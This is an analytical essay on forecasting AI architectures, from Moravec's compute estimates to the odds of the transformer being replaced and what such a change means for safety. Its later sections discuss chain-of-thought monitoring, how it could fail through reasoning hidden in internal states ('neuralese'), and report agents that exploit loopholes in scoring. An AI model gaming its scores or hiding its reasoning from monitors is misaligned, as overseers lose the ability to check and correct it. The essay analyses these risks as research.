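The roboticist Hans Moravec put computing power at the centre of AI's history while he was still a student at Stanford. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations per second, each on an entire image of a million points. The computer most AI researchers used took 160 seconds to do one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow (10,000 × 160). He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years.

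McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, was not convinced. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. He was also not sure that the ideas of the time would be enough, even with a billion times more computing power. But he accepted that the shortest path might include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

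In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) later used the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to estimate the computing power needed to match the whole brain. By his account, the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times per second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. This estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as the retina, and that programmers can find equally efficient methods for it.

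Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, set out how his forecasts had changed:

| Time of forecast | Operations per second needed | When they would be available |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | In about 20 years, with spending like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | By about 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
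| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

Moravec pushed his date back by more than 40 years, partly because his estimate of the computation needed rose a hundredfold. He had also stopped expecting governments to pay for a huge project and was waiting for ordinary computers to become cheap enough. His later dates look much better than his first ones, since AI became far more capable in the 2020s. But that progress came mostly from large data centres, not the $1,000 machines he had in mind.

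Computers became much cheaper between the 1950s and the 1980s, but AI researchers mostly kept using machines that did about a million instructions per second. The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or the most powerful one (Hanson and Moravec 1998). If it depended on the typical one, he suggested, funders could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec considered giving all the equipment to 1 percent of AI sites. Each would then have about 100 times as much power, or roughly 13 years of progress if computers double in speed every two years. A forecaster therefore has to know both what computation costs and how much of it the largest projects can use.

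Moravec's most useful observation was that different kinds of programs work at different levels of computing power. At one million instructions per second, carefully hand-written programs did best. When ordinary computers reached ten million, programs could read most printed text with human-designed detectors. Above 100 million, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. Anyone who extended this pattern in 1995 would have expected learning to take over more tasks.

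It would not have settled the bet between Jackel and Vapnik, because support vector machines learn too. The amount of computation the two methods need is a further clue. A support vector machine that uses a kernel may have to compare every pair of training examples, which is about 720 billion pairs for ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures. A neural network can process the pictures one at a time, so it was better placed to benefit from very large datasets.

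### The Bitter Lesson and Brooks's reply

In March 2019, two months after Hao's article, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* drew a general rule from 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress levels off. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that uses much more computation, through search or learning. Sutton calls the lesson "bitter" because this approach beats the methods researchers prefer.

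Sutton's first example is chess. The computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, except that the programs also learned by playing against themselves. Sutton tells the histories of speech recognition and computer vision the same way. Someone who applied his rule in 2019 would have correctly expected deep learning to keep improving.

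A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that Sutton had overlooked the human work that went into the winning methods. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. Without that design, Brooks wrote, learning would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture, plan the training and label the data. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, takes Brooks's point to be that none of Sutton's successes relied on search and learning alone.

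Brooks was right that design matters, as the large efficiency gains since AlexNet show. Sutton can reply that the amount of built-in knowledge still tends to fall. For example, transformers can process images without convolution, though people had to invent transformers. A reader commenting on Brooks's essay suggested a good compromise, building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but not right ones. Convolution mostly does this, because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in a picture.

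Brooks also argued that relying on computation was too expensive to continue. He cited chip designers who thought the doubling time for a single chip's computing power was lengthening from one year to twenty. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. These concerns about cost and energy were reasonable, but they made a poor forecast of AI progress. Companies bought far more chips and spent far more on each model, so training computation kept growing quickly.

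KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) raises a different objection, that many researchers want to understand intelligence, not just get higher scores. That is a good reason to study the brain or the mathematics of learning, but it does not affect Sutton's prediction about which systems will perform best.

### What the computing-power history leaves open

Of the four alternatives, the computing-power history fits these cases best. It helps explain why neural networks struggled in the 1990s and succeeded in 2012, and why deep learning was not replaced after its first decade. It also directs attention to budgets and datasets, which forecasters can measure.

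Sutton, like everyone else, chose his examples after he knew which methods had won. He writes that statistical methods beat methods built on human knowledge in a DARPA speech recognition competition in the 1970s. Koch and Peterson describe DARPA's speech work of that period as a last attempt with symbolic methods, and date the decisive contests to 1987 and 1988. Sutton's account makes the victory of statistical methods look earlier and more clear-cut than theirs does.

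The rule is also harder to apply in advance than Sutton's examples suggest. The Fifth Generation project planned to search for answers on parallel machines, and search is one of the two methods that Sutton says benefit from more computation. A forecaster could have used the Bitter Lesson to predict that the project would succeed for that reason, or that it would fail because people would have to write the facts and rules.

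It is no more useful for choosing between two architectures that both learn from data. In 2017, it could not have shown that the transformer would gain more from added computation than the LSTM.

Even Sutton's own use of the lesson is open to dispute. He considers language models a dead end, although they turn enormous amounts of computation into better performance and so look like a clear success for the lesson.

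## Estimating the chance that an architecture will be replaced

A forecaster can estimate the probability that something will replace the transformer by asking experts or by counting past replacements. Experts have a mixed record on AI, and some of the best-known evidence about that record is wrong. Counting gives estimates from 19 to 70 percent for the next five years, depending on what the forecaster counts.

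### The record of AI forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when people would create AI. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years ahead. The paper concluded that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts.

The comparison with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the dataset had no column for expertise. It had one for predictions based on "expert authority", which usually meant that an expert had given no further reasons, and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read this as a list of experts. Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by type of person. AI Impacts' *Can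 AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his figures:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The difference between the groups doesn't show that the AGI researchers knew more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Armstrong also called the data "incredibly sparse".

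The sample of past AI forecasts is also narrow. In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 for the funder Open Philanthropy. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one man's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser advised against drawing strong conclusions from the collection.

Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate how optimistic the early experts were. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky said the quotation was made up. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 percent wrongly expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42 percent thought they would take more than 50.

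Later forecasts have not all erred in the same direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes a 2021 review of 64 resolved questions about AI that found only weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her forecasts about software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

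Most of these forecasts were about AI capabilities. In another 2016 study, Muehlhauser argued that capabilities are probably easier to forecast than the technical solutions behind them, because economic incentives act more strongly on capabilities. Many companies, for example, will pay for better translation software whatever its architecture.

Experts can still sometimes see the direction of technical change. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. This fairly describes a neural network. Two years later he wrote that imitating the brain's neurons had a long-range future but would probably not produce much in the next decade or two. He was right on both points, but nobody could have used them to predict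 that the change would come in 2012.

### Laplace's rule and the nine years since 2017

Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating probabilities from very little evidence. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Nothing has replaced the transformer in the nine years since 2017. If each year counts as one trial, the chance of a replacement in the next year is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

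The rule assumes that the yearly chance of replacement is fixed but unknown, and that every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. We can picture this by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and calling it the bar. Each year we draw another number, and we count a replacement if it falls below the bar. After nine years without a replacement, the bar is the lowest of the ten numbers drawn so far. The next number is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest among the eleven, so the chance that it falls below the bar and counts as a replacement is 1 in 11.

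The same reasoning applies to longer periods. After five more years there will be 15 numbers, and each of the five new ones has a 1 in 15 chance of being the lowest. The chance of at least one replacement is therefore 5/15, or about 33 percent.

Before any evidence, Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first trial, which is a strange starting point. A forecaster who used it when the transformer appeared would have given a 50 percent chance of a replacement within a year if each year counted as a trial, or within a day if each day did. The discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* includes this objection. The problem shrinks as years pass without a replacement. With months as trials, the five-year estimate is now 60/169, or 36 percent, and Lindy's law gives the same percentage.

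In a report for Open Philanthropy on when AGI will arrive, Tom Davidson dealt with the problem by choosing the chance for the first trial separately. If the transformer had a 1 in 10 chance of being replaced in its first year, the estimate would be 1/19 (about 5 percent) for the coming year and 5/23 (about 22 percent) for the next five. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the method is meant for someone who knows almost nothing about how AI develops. Davidson's central estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036, but other choices he found plausible gave results from 1 to 18 percent.

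### Other reference classes and another clock

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. The standard history has two shifts in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop, so Laplace's rule gives a 3/72 chance, or about 4 percent, of another shift in the next year. Hao's article lists one technique per decade, or five shifts in about 60 years, which gives a 6/62 chance, or about 10 percent.

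A forecaster can also count research effort instead of calendar years. Counting years gives a year in which a hundred people looked for new architectures the same weight as a year in which ten thousand did. If research effort has grown by 25 percent a year, and the effort in the transformer's first year is one unit, the nine years contain 1 + 1.25 + 1.25² + … + 1.25⁸ = 25.8 units, and the next year will contain 1.25⁹ = 7.45. If each unit is a trial, the chance for the next year is 7.45/(25.8 + 7.45 + 1), or about 22 percent.

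| What the forecaster counts | Next year | Next five years |
|---|---|---|
| Two shifts in 70 years | 4% | 19% |
| No replacement in nine years, with a 1 in 10 chance in the first | 5% | 22% |
| No replacement in nine years | 9% | 33% |
| Five shifts in 60 years | 10% | 39% |
| No replacement in 25.8 units of effort | 22% | 70% |

Because there are so few events to count, these estimates depend mostly on the assumptions a forecaster makes before counting, and new data would hardly change them. Another year without a replacement would lower the third row's five-year estimate from 33 to 31 percent, and an extra shift in the standard history would raise that history's yearly estimate only from 4 to about 6 percent. Counting effort instead of years raises the third row's five-year estimate to 70 percent.

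Some rows deserve more weight than others. The two history rows mix changes of architecture with much broader changes, and the list of decades is inaccurate in several places. The effort row assumes that a unit of research is as likely to produce a successor now as it was in 2017. If good ideas get harder to find as fast as effort grows, the two effects cancel out and calendar years are the better measure. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes roughly this balance for AI progress as a whole in the period before AI systems did much of the research, but nobody has measured it for architectures. The row for nine plain years is a sensible starting point, but the true chance could easily be half or twice that row's estimate.

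### Invention, proof at scale and adoption

An architecture is replaced in three stages. Someone has to invent a better design, a developer has to show that it works in a very large model, and other developers have to adopt it. The transformer was invented in 2017, and the most convincing proof that it worked at scale came in 2020, with GPT-3. Using a base rate means treating a replacement as one sudden event, but a forecaster who follows the three stages separately can update the estimate long before a replacement is complete.

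| Stage | Early signs | Signs against |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Independent teams compare the design with a transformer at several sizes, and its scaling exponent is better | Only the inventor reports a gain, or the gain shrinks in larger models |
| Proof at scale | A frontier-sized model does well on long documents and many-step reasoning | Weaknesses appear that small tests missed, as MiniMax reported |
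| Adoption | Competitors use the design in their main products and remove their remaining attention layers | Competitors mix a few of the new layers into transformers, or go back to attention |

A better scaling exponent, meaning that loss falls faster as computation grows, matters only if the difference is large enough. In tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's exponent was 0.093, and its advantage over the LSTM grew 1.9 times with every tenfold increase in computation. The loss of a new design with an exponent of 0.100 would fall faster than the transformer's, but its advantage would grow in proportion to *C*^(1 − 0.093/0.100), or *C*^0.07, where *C* is computation. That is about 1.2 times for every tenfold increase. After a millionfold increase, the advantage would be only 2.6 times as large as at the start, a gain that a competitor might match by improving its training data.

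A small difference in slope is also hard to measure. To be useful as an early sign, a test should cover at least a hundredfold range of computation, and the researchers should tune both designs equally well.

### A question for the end of 2030

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to score old long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to judge. The information needed to judge the precise ones was sometimes hard to find. A question about architecture can have both problems, because people disagree about what counts as a transformer and companies keep their designs secret.

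Here is one that avoids most of them. Take the language model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, on 31 December 2030. Consider only models whose developers have published the weights or a full description of the layers. Then look at the layers that move information between tokens, and choose one of three outcomes:

- **Replacement:** none of these layers looks up individual earlier tokens.
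- **Absorption:** some of them do, but fewer than half.
- **No replacement or absorption:** at least half of them do.

Full and sparse attention look up individual tokens, while linear attention and Mamba do not. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro would count as absorption, because only 24 of their 93 layers use full or sparse attention. A model made entirely of Mamba layers would count as a replacement, as would any design not yet invented that works without such lookups. Leaving out secret designs may exclude the most capable model, but it ensures that someone can settle the question.

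The deadline is about four years away, so Laplace's rule, applied to nine years without a replacement, gives 4/14, or 29 percent. That is probably too high, because the rule doesn't account for absorption, which is how the leading designs have been changing.

Multiplying the chances of the three stages gives a lower number, 8 percent. The chance that someone invents a design good enough to do without any lookups, early enough to matter, might be 50 percent. Many groups are trying, but pure RetNet and Mamba models did not reach the frontier, and a fixed-size memory has trouble with exact recall. If someone does invent such a design, the chance that it holds up in a very large model might be 40 percent. If it holds up, the chance that the leading published model uses it throughout by the deadline might also be 40 percent, because a developer can get much of the benefit from a hybrid that keeps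 some attention as a safeguard.

These inputs are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. It is about 3 percent if the chance at each stage is 30 percent, and about 25 percent if the chances are 70, 60 and 60 percent. Multiplying the chances can also make a forecast too low if the forecaster forgets that each one assumes success at the stage before. For example, a design that has passed careful tests at several sizes is a much better candidate for a large model than a typical new idea.

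Absorption is the most likely of the three outcomes, at perhaps 60 percent, since K3.1 Pro already meets the definition. That leaves about 32 percent for a return to designs in which most layers use some form of attention with lookups, which is a real possibility given MiniMax's M2 and M3.

### AI systems that do architecture research

All these estimates assume that research continues roughly as before, but AI systems now do a growing part of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the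 evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Cotra estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training computation, so if better algorithms alone caused the doubling, algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She allows for 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour grows, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires about 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises her estimate to roughly 10 times to account for harder problems. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

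The estimate for 2030 again depends on whether time is measured in calendar years or in the amount of research done. If architecture research moves twice as fast until then, four calendar years contain eight years of research at the old rate, and Laplace's rule gives 8/18, or 44 percent, instead of 29 percent. At ten times the speed, it gives 40/50, or 80 percent. The twofold speedup is easier to defend because the tenfold calculation accounts only for labour, and experiments also need chips.

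Even a doubling may be too much for this kind of research. The agents are best at improving something that a computer can score. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions that AI agents produced for AI research tasks. The largest group, 111 of them, stacked known techniques on top of a standard approach. After a manual review, only three counted as novel. When agents departed from standard techniques, they more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than found a new approach that worked.

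*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes another experiment, in which an agent worked directly on a network's architecture to improve its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy rose 27 percentage points, mostly from the agent's first successful change, which added a feedforward sublayer, a standard part of transformers. Adjusting the training recipe added 2.6 points, and changing to a four-stage layout added 0.15. This was useful engineering, but the agent mostly rediscovered things people already knew.

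METR's broader report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar gap. METR rated public models by how long people need for the tasks the models can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Designing a good test, like choosing a direction for architecture research, takes judgement about which questions are worth asking. The gap is narrowing, as METR rated the best recent designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

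Other evaluators have reached cautious conclusions. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches the same conclusion from two case studies and argues that most existing tests cover only narrow tasks with easily checked results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These results are evidence against full automation of research today, but weaker evidence about 2030, because the relevant abilities have been improving within months.

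AI labour also helps less with the second stage. Because an architecture's advantage may appear only at large scale, an agent that tests thousands of ideas on small models could discard the best one. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) raises this possibility for AI research in general: if much progress depends on algorithms that help only at new scales, faster researchers would still have to wait for more computing power. He adds that Anthropic's doubling rules out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, and that METR foresaw none, but he still considers limits on computing power plausible later.

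### The hardware lottery

Existing chips and software make the transformer less likely to be replaced. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades, until graphics chips became available. A more recent example from Hooker is Hinton's capsule networks, whose operations ran poorly on chips optimised for multiplying large grids of numbers. The transformer suits these chips because much of its computation is that kind of multiplication.

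The hardware lottery can keep a worse design in use. Suppose a new architecture needs half as many operations as the transformer, but existing chips carry them out at a quarter of the speed. Training it then takes twice as long and costs twice as much. Unless its advantage grows with scale, it will never match the transformer's cost without better chips or software, and developers have little reason to pay for those.

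The nine-year record already reflects some of this protection, but companies have invested far more in running transformers since 2017, so the protection may be stronger now. However, chip makers have reasons to support several designs, as Etched eventually did, and Moonshot went from its first trial of Kimi Linear to Kimi K3 in only nine months. Hybrids are easier to introduce than complete replacements because most of the existing software still works.

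AI may weaken the software half of the lottery. Much of the work that a new architecture requires is making unfamiliar operations run fast, and AI may shorten that work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that further trains a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This was a small pilot that compared two AI models on one task. Faster programming also doesn't replace a chip that takes years to design and manufacture.

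For the 2030 question, AI-run research is a reason to raise the chance of invention from 50 to perhaps 65 percent. Proof at scale can stay at 40 percent, because it still requires very large training runs. Adoption can also stay at 40 percent, because faster programming makes it more likely while heavier investment in transformers makes it less likely. The estimate for replacement then rises from 8 to about 10 percent. If independent teams published a clearly better scaling exponent for a design without lookups in 2027, invention would be nearly certain and the estimate would rise to about 16 percent. If the result then held in a frontier-sized model, only adoption would remain, and the estimate would be 40 percent.

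## What a change of architecture would mean for AI safety

Safety researchers have to guess what kind of AI they will face, and some of their methods would fail on a different kind. The most vulnerable is reading a model's written reasoning, which depends on the model needing to work through hard problems in words. Hybrid architectures such as Kimi K3's appear to have left that need mostly intact. So far, a training mistake at Google has done more measurable harm to the method than any new architecture.

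### Yudkowsky's objection to neural networks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, criticised a popular argument for neural networks in November 2008. The argument was that neural networks must be the answer because logical AI had failed for decades. Yudkowsky replied that the failure of one design is no evidence for any particular alternative. In a summary posted with a rerun of *Logical or Connectionist AI?* on the forum LessWrong, MinibearRex (2012) calls logical AI and neural networks "just two different designs out of many possible ones". Bayesian networks, for example, fit neither category. Yudkowsky added that neural networks had also gone 30 years without producing real AI. From that alone, he concluded only that nobody should still be presenting them as the revolutionary new idea.

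This was a sound criticism of histories that reduce AI to two sides, although Yudkowsky repeated another part of the standard history, that Minsky and Papert had killed off neural network research for ten years. But anyone who took the post as advice on where to look would have turned away from the approach that won, which produced AlexNet four years later.

The best reply available in 2008 was that human brains are networks of neurons, so some neural network can be intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that a design can share one feature with the brain without sharing its intelligence. Neither side gave enough weight to computing power, which was about to make the old networks far more useful.

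His defenders say he was attacking the marketing of neural networks, and that his real worry was that nobody understood them well enough to trust them with great power. That worry is still reasonable. His critics say he didn't write in those years like someone who expected neural networks to succeed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, did adjust its research to account for machine learning. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presents a 2016 research agenda based on the possibility that human-level AI would resemble the machine learning of the day. In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky guessed that it would take zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers to reach AI smarter than humanity.

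His conclusion that such AI would probably be disastrous did not change with the technology. His argument may be general enough to cover both kinds of system. But critics say the change ought to matter, because today's models learn from human writing and may pick up human values and ways of thinking from it. Anyone who thinks this makes AI safer has a reason to worry about a successor that learns some other way.

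### Christiano's case for working with existing methods

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), argued for studying "prosaic" AGI, which developers would build by scaling up known methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10 percent, which he thought was enough to make it the largest focus of alignment research. He argued that researchers could start at once, and that much of what they learned would probably apply to other kinds of AI. The work was also most urgent if AGI came soon, which would leave less time to invent a new approach.

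Christiano also put a limit on how much safety researchers lose by not knowing the final design. If four designs are equally likely and each needs a completely different approach to safety, a researcher who picks one has a 1 in 4 chance of doing useful work. Knowing the right design in advance would therefore make the work at most four times as productive. In general, if the most likely design has probability *p*, the gain from knowing is at most 1/*p*. He thought the unknowns most likely to matter were large architectural choices, and that there were only a few plausible ones.

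The transformer appeared seven months later, and his bet held up well under the new architecture. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system from people's choices between pairs of its attempts, which they tested on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later used the same basic method to turn a transformer into ChatGPT. The switch to transformers did not matter because the method needs only outputs that people can compare and a network that can learn from rewards.

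Christiano was less accurate about training methods. He expected prosaic AGI to learn mainly by reinforcement learning, but language models first learned to imitate human text, and reinforcement learning became central only with the reasoning models of 2024.

The most serious objection came from researchers at MIRI, who thought that nobody could make such systems safe without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, and that if this one had none, the world needed to find out early because it would then have to rely on agreements to hold back. Ten years later, the question is still open. Christiano was right about which systems to study, but that does not show that the resulting methods will work on much more capable ones.

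### Byrnes's brain-like successor

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) takes the opposite view, that language models will never become superintelligent but a different approach, closer to how the brain learns, eventually will. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome, yet people used that one design to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which researchers have not found.

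He expects the change to be sudden. He guesses that once the new approach does anything that looks like early AGI, getting it to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of work. He also expects that one gaming graphics chip will be enough to train a human-level system, using about a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. He thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

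Byrnes accepts that valuable technologies rarely appear this way, but he gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem then unsolved despite a $1 million prize, to show that a large reward does not guarantee a quick discovery. Mathematicians proved it with the help of AI in November 2026. His general point still holds, but the proof counts against his expectation that language models would be research tools much like earlier software. His argument may not depend on that expectation, since he says he might not care whether people or language models discover the new approach, and the danger he describes begins after the discovery.

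The best reply is that before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would probably have a less efficient version of the same method running in a large data centre, where it would already be useful. Evolution also works in small steps, so each part of the brain's method probably helped on its own. Byrnes answers that nobody would notice the early versions, because they would do nothing that language models could not already do.

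The history of neural networks fits the reply better. Convolutional networks were reading cheques 16 years before AlexNet, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as training budgets did. One very uncertain estimate puts that advantage at 352 times for a 2023 budget, and even this is smaller than the saving Byrnes expects. But these are only two cases, and neither involved copying the brain. The date he forecasts is also still years away.

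### What each safety method relies on

The three bets concern AI as a whole, but most safety work is narrower, and a change of architecture would affect some safety methods much more than others.

| Method | What it relies on | Effect of hybrids so far | What would weaken it further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | The model has to work through hard problems in words | Probably small | Reasoning in internal states |
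| Interpretability tools | The model's internal structure is familiar | Clear, and at least one tool needed an addition | Removing all attention to individual tokens |
| Compute thresholds | More capable models take more computation to train | Small | A much more efficient way to learn |
| Testing before release | The model stays the same after the tests | None | Learning after release |

### Reading a model's reasoning

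A reasoning model writes out its steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposed having a second AI system read this reasoning and flag anything suspicious, so that the developer can block an action or examine it more closely. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the paper, and Hinton and Sutskever endorsed it. Models that exploit a flaw in a test often write openly that they are doing so. The reasoning can also alert a developer to a broken test.

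The method works best when a model has to write things down, which happens because of how transformers are built. Information moves up from the first layer to the last. A token can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but information from a higher layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers can provide, some of the work has to pass through the text.

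That does not guarantee that people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues also rely on the fact that models learn from human writing and so tend to use words as people do. They warn that some relevant reasoning may stay inside the model, and that some harmful actions may not take much reasoning. On easier tasks, a model may write out its steps without needing to, which is a weaker basis for safety.

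This protection is fairly new. An LSTM updates its memory one token at a time, so the number of consecutive processing steps grows with the length of the text even if the network writes nothing. The transformer, introduced in 2017, removed this recurrence, so reading a longer text no longer adds consecutive steps.

Hybrids bring back a running memory, but a more limited one. A linear-attention layer can only fade, correct and add to its memory, and it passes the result to the layer above. Kimi K3 can also draw on the outputs of earlier blocks of layers, but this information also moves upwards. K3 should therefore still need to write out long chains of reasoning. This is an inference from its design, and testing how well K3 solves hard problems without writing out its reasoning would provide better evidence.

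Hybrids may even help the method last. Linear attention reduces the compute needed for a long chain of thought, so developers have less reason to look for a replacement.

A greater threat may be that ordinary models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that such gains in recent leading models already cast doubt on the future of monitoring written reasoning. It lists three ways monitoring can fail: the text may lack the information a monitor needs, the information may be there but hard to understand, or the monitor may misjudge clear text. The first is the most serious, because even a perfect monitor cannot use missing information. The paper also found that developers can train models to be easier to monitor, including models whose reasoning had become less informative, but it leaves open how well this lasts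 through further training.

Some researchers want to use a model's written reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Such a case would depend explicitly on a forecast about architecture. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that leading systems would have to "keep looking like LLMs" with readable reasoning, or developers would have to train another model to translate the internal reasoning into text. Developers would also need to show that a model cannot cause a catastrophe through steps it doesn't write down.

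### The AI 2027 forecast about internal reasoning

A model could avoid writing out its reasoning by feeding the internal numbers from its last layer back into its first. Korbak and colleagues say this kind of design would lose the safety advantage of readable reasoning. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, calls the result "neuralese" and describes a fictional company adopting it in March 2027.

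Developers are interested in models that pass an internal state from one step to the next, rather than a token, because the state can hold much more information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. An internal state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many, though a model would not use all of that.

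If each step needs the internal state from the step before, the model cannot process a training text in parallel. The same obstacle held back the LSTM. It matters less in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its answers one token at a time anyway.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues knew of no leading company that used the method in its best models. They forecast that it would be much more worthwhile by April 2027, because techniques would improve and developers would spend a larger share of training on the later stages. The second reason has held up, since reinforcement learning has become a major part of training.

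As of early December 2026, no leading model is publicly known to have made the predicted shift to reasoning mainly in internal states. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all had to deal with training errors involving their models' written reasoning, which shows that recent models from all three reason in text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its hidden reasoning, but "hidden" there means only that users cannot read it. However, companies keep their newest designs secret, so outsiders could miss a change.

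The clearest public example is Pathway's model, which has 150 million weights. Kimi K3 is nearly 19,000 times as large. In Lorica (2026), *What Comes After Transformers?*, Pathway's head, Zuzanna Stamirowska, says that putting reasoning into words is not the best way to reason. The results are the company's own, and they do not show that the method would work in a leading general-purpose model.

The forecast has four months left and is about costs and benefits, which a company could assess privately. Kokotajlo and colleagues also allowed for other routes to a similar outcome, such as artificial languages that people cannot read, or training that makes written reasoning look better than it is. They added that models might still be thinking in mostly honest English when they begin to automate AI research, which would make the outlook more hopeful. So many alternatives make the broad warning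 hard to disprove, but the narrow forecast is easier to judge, and the evidence so far is against it.

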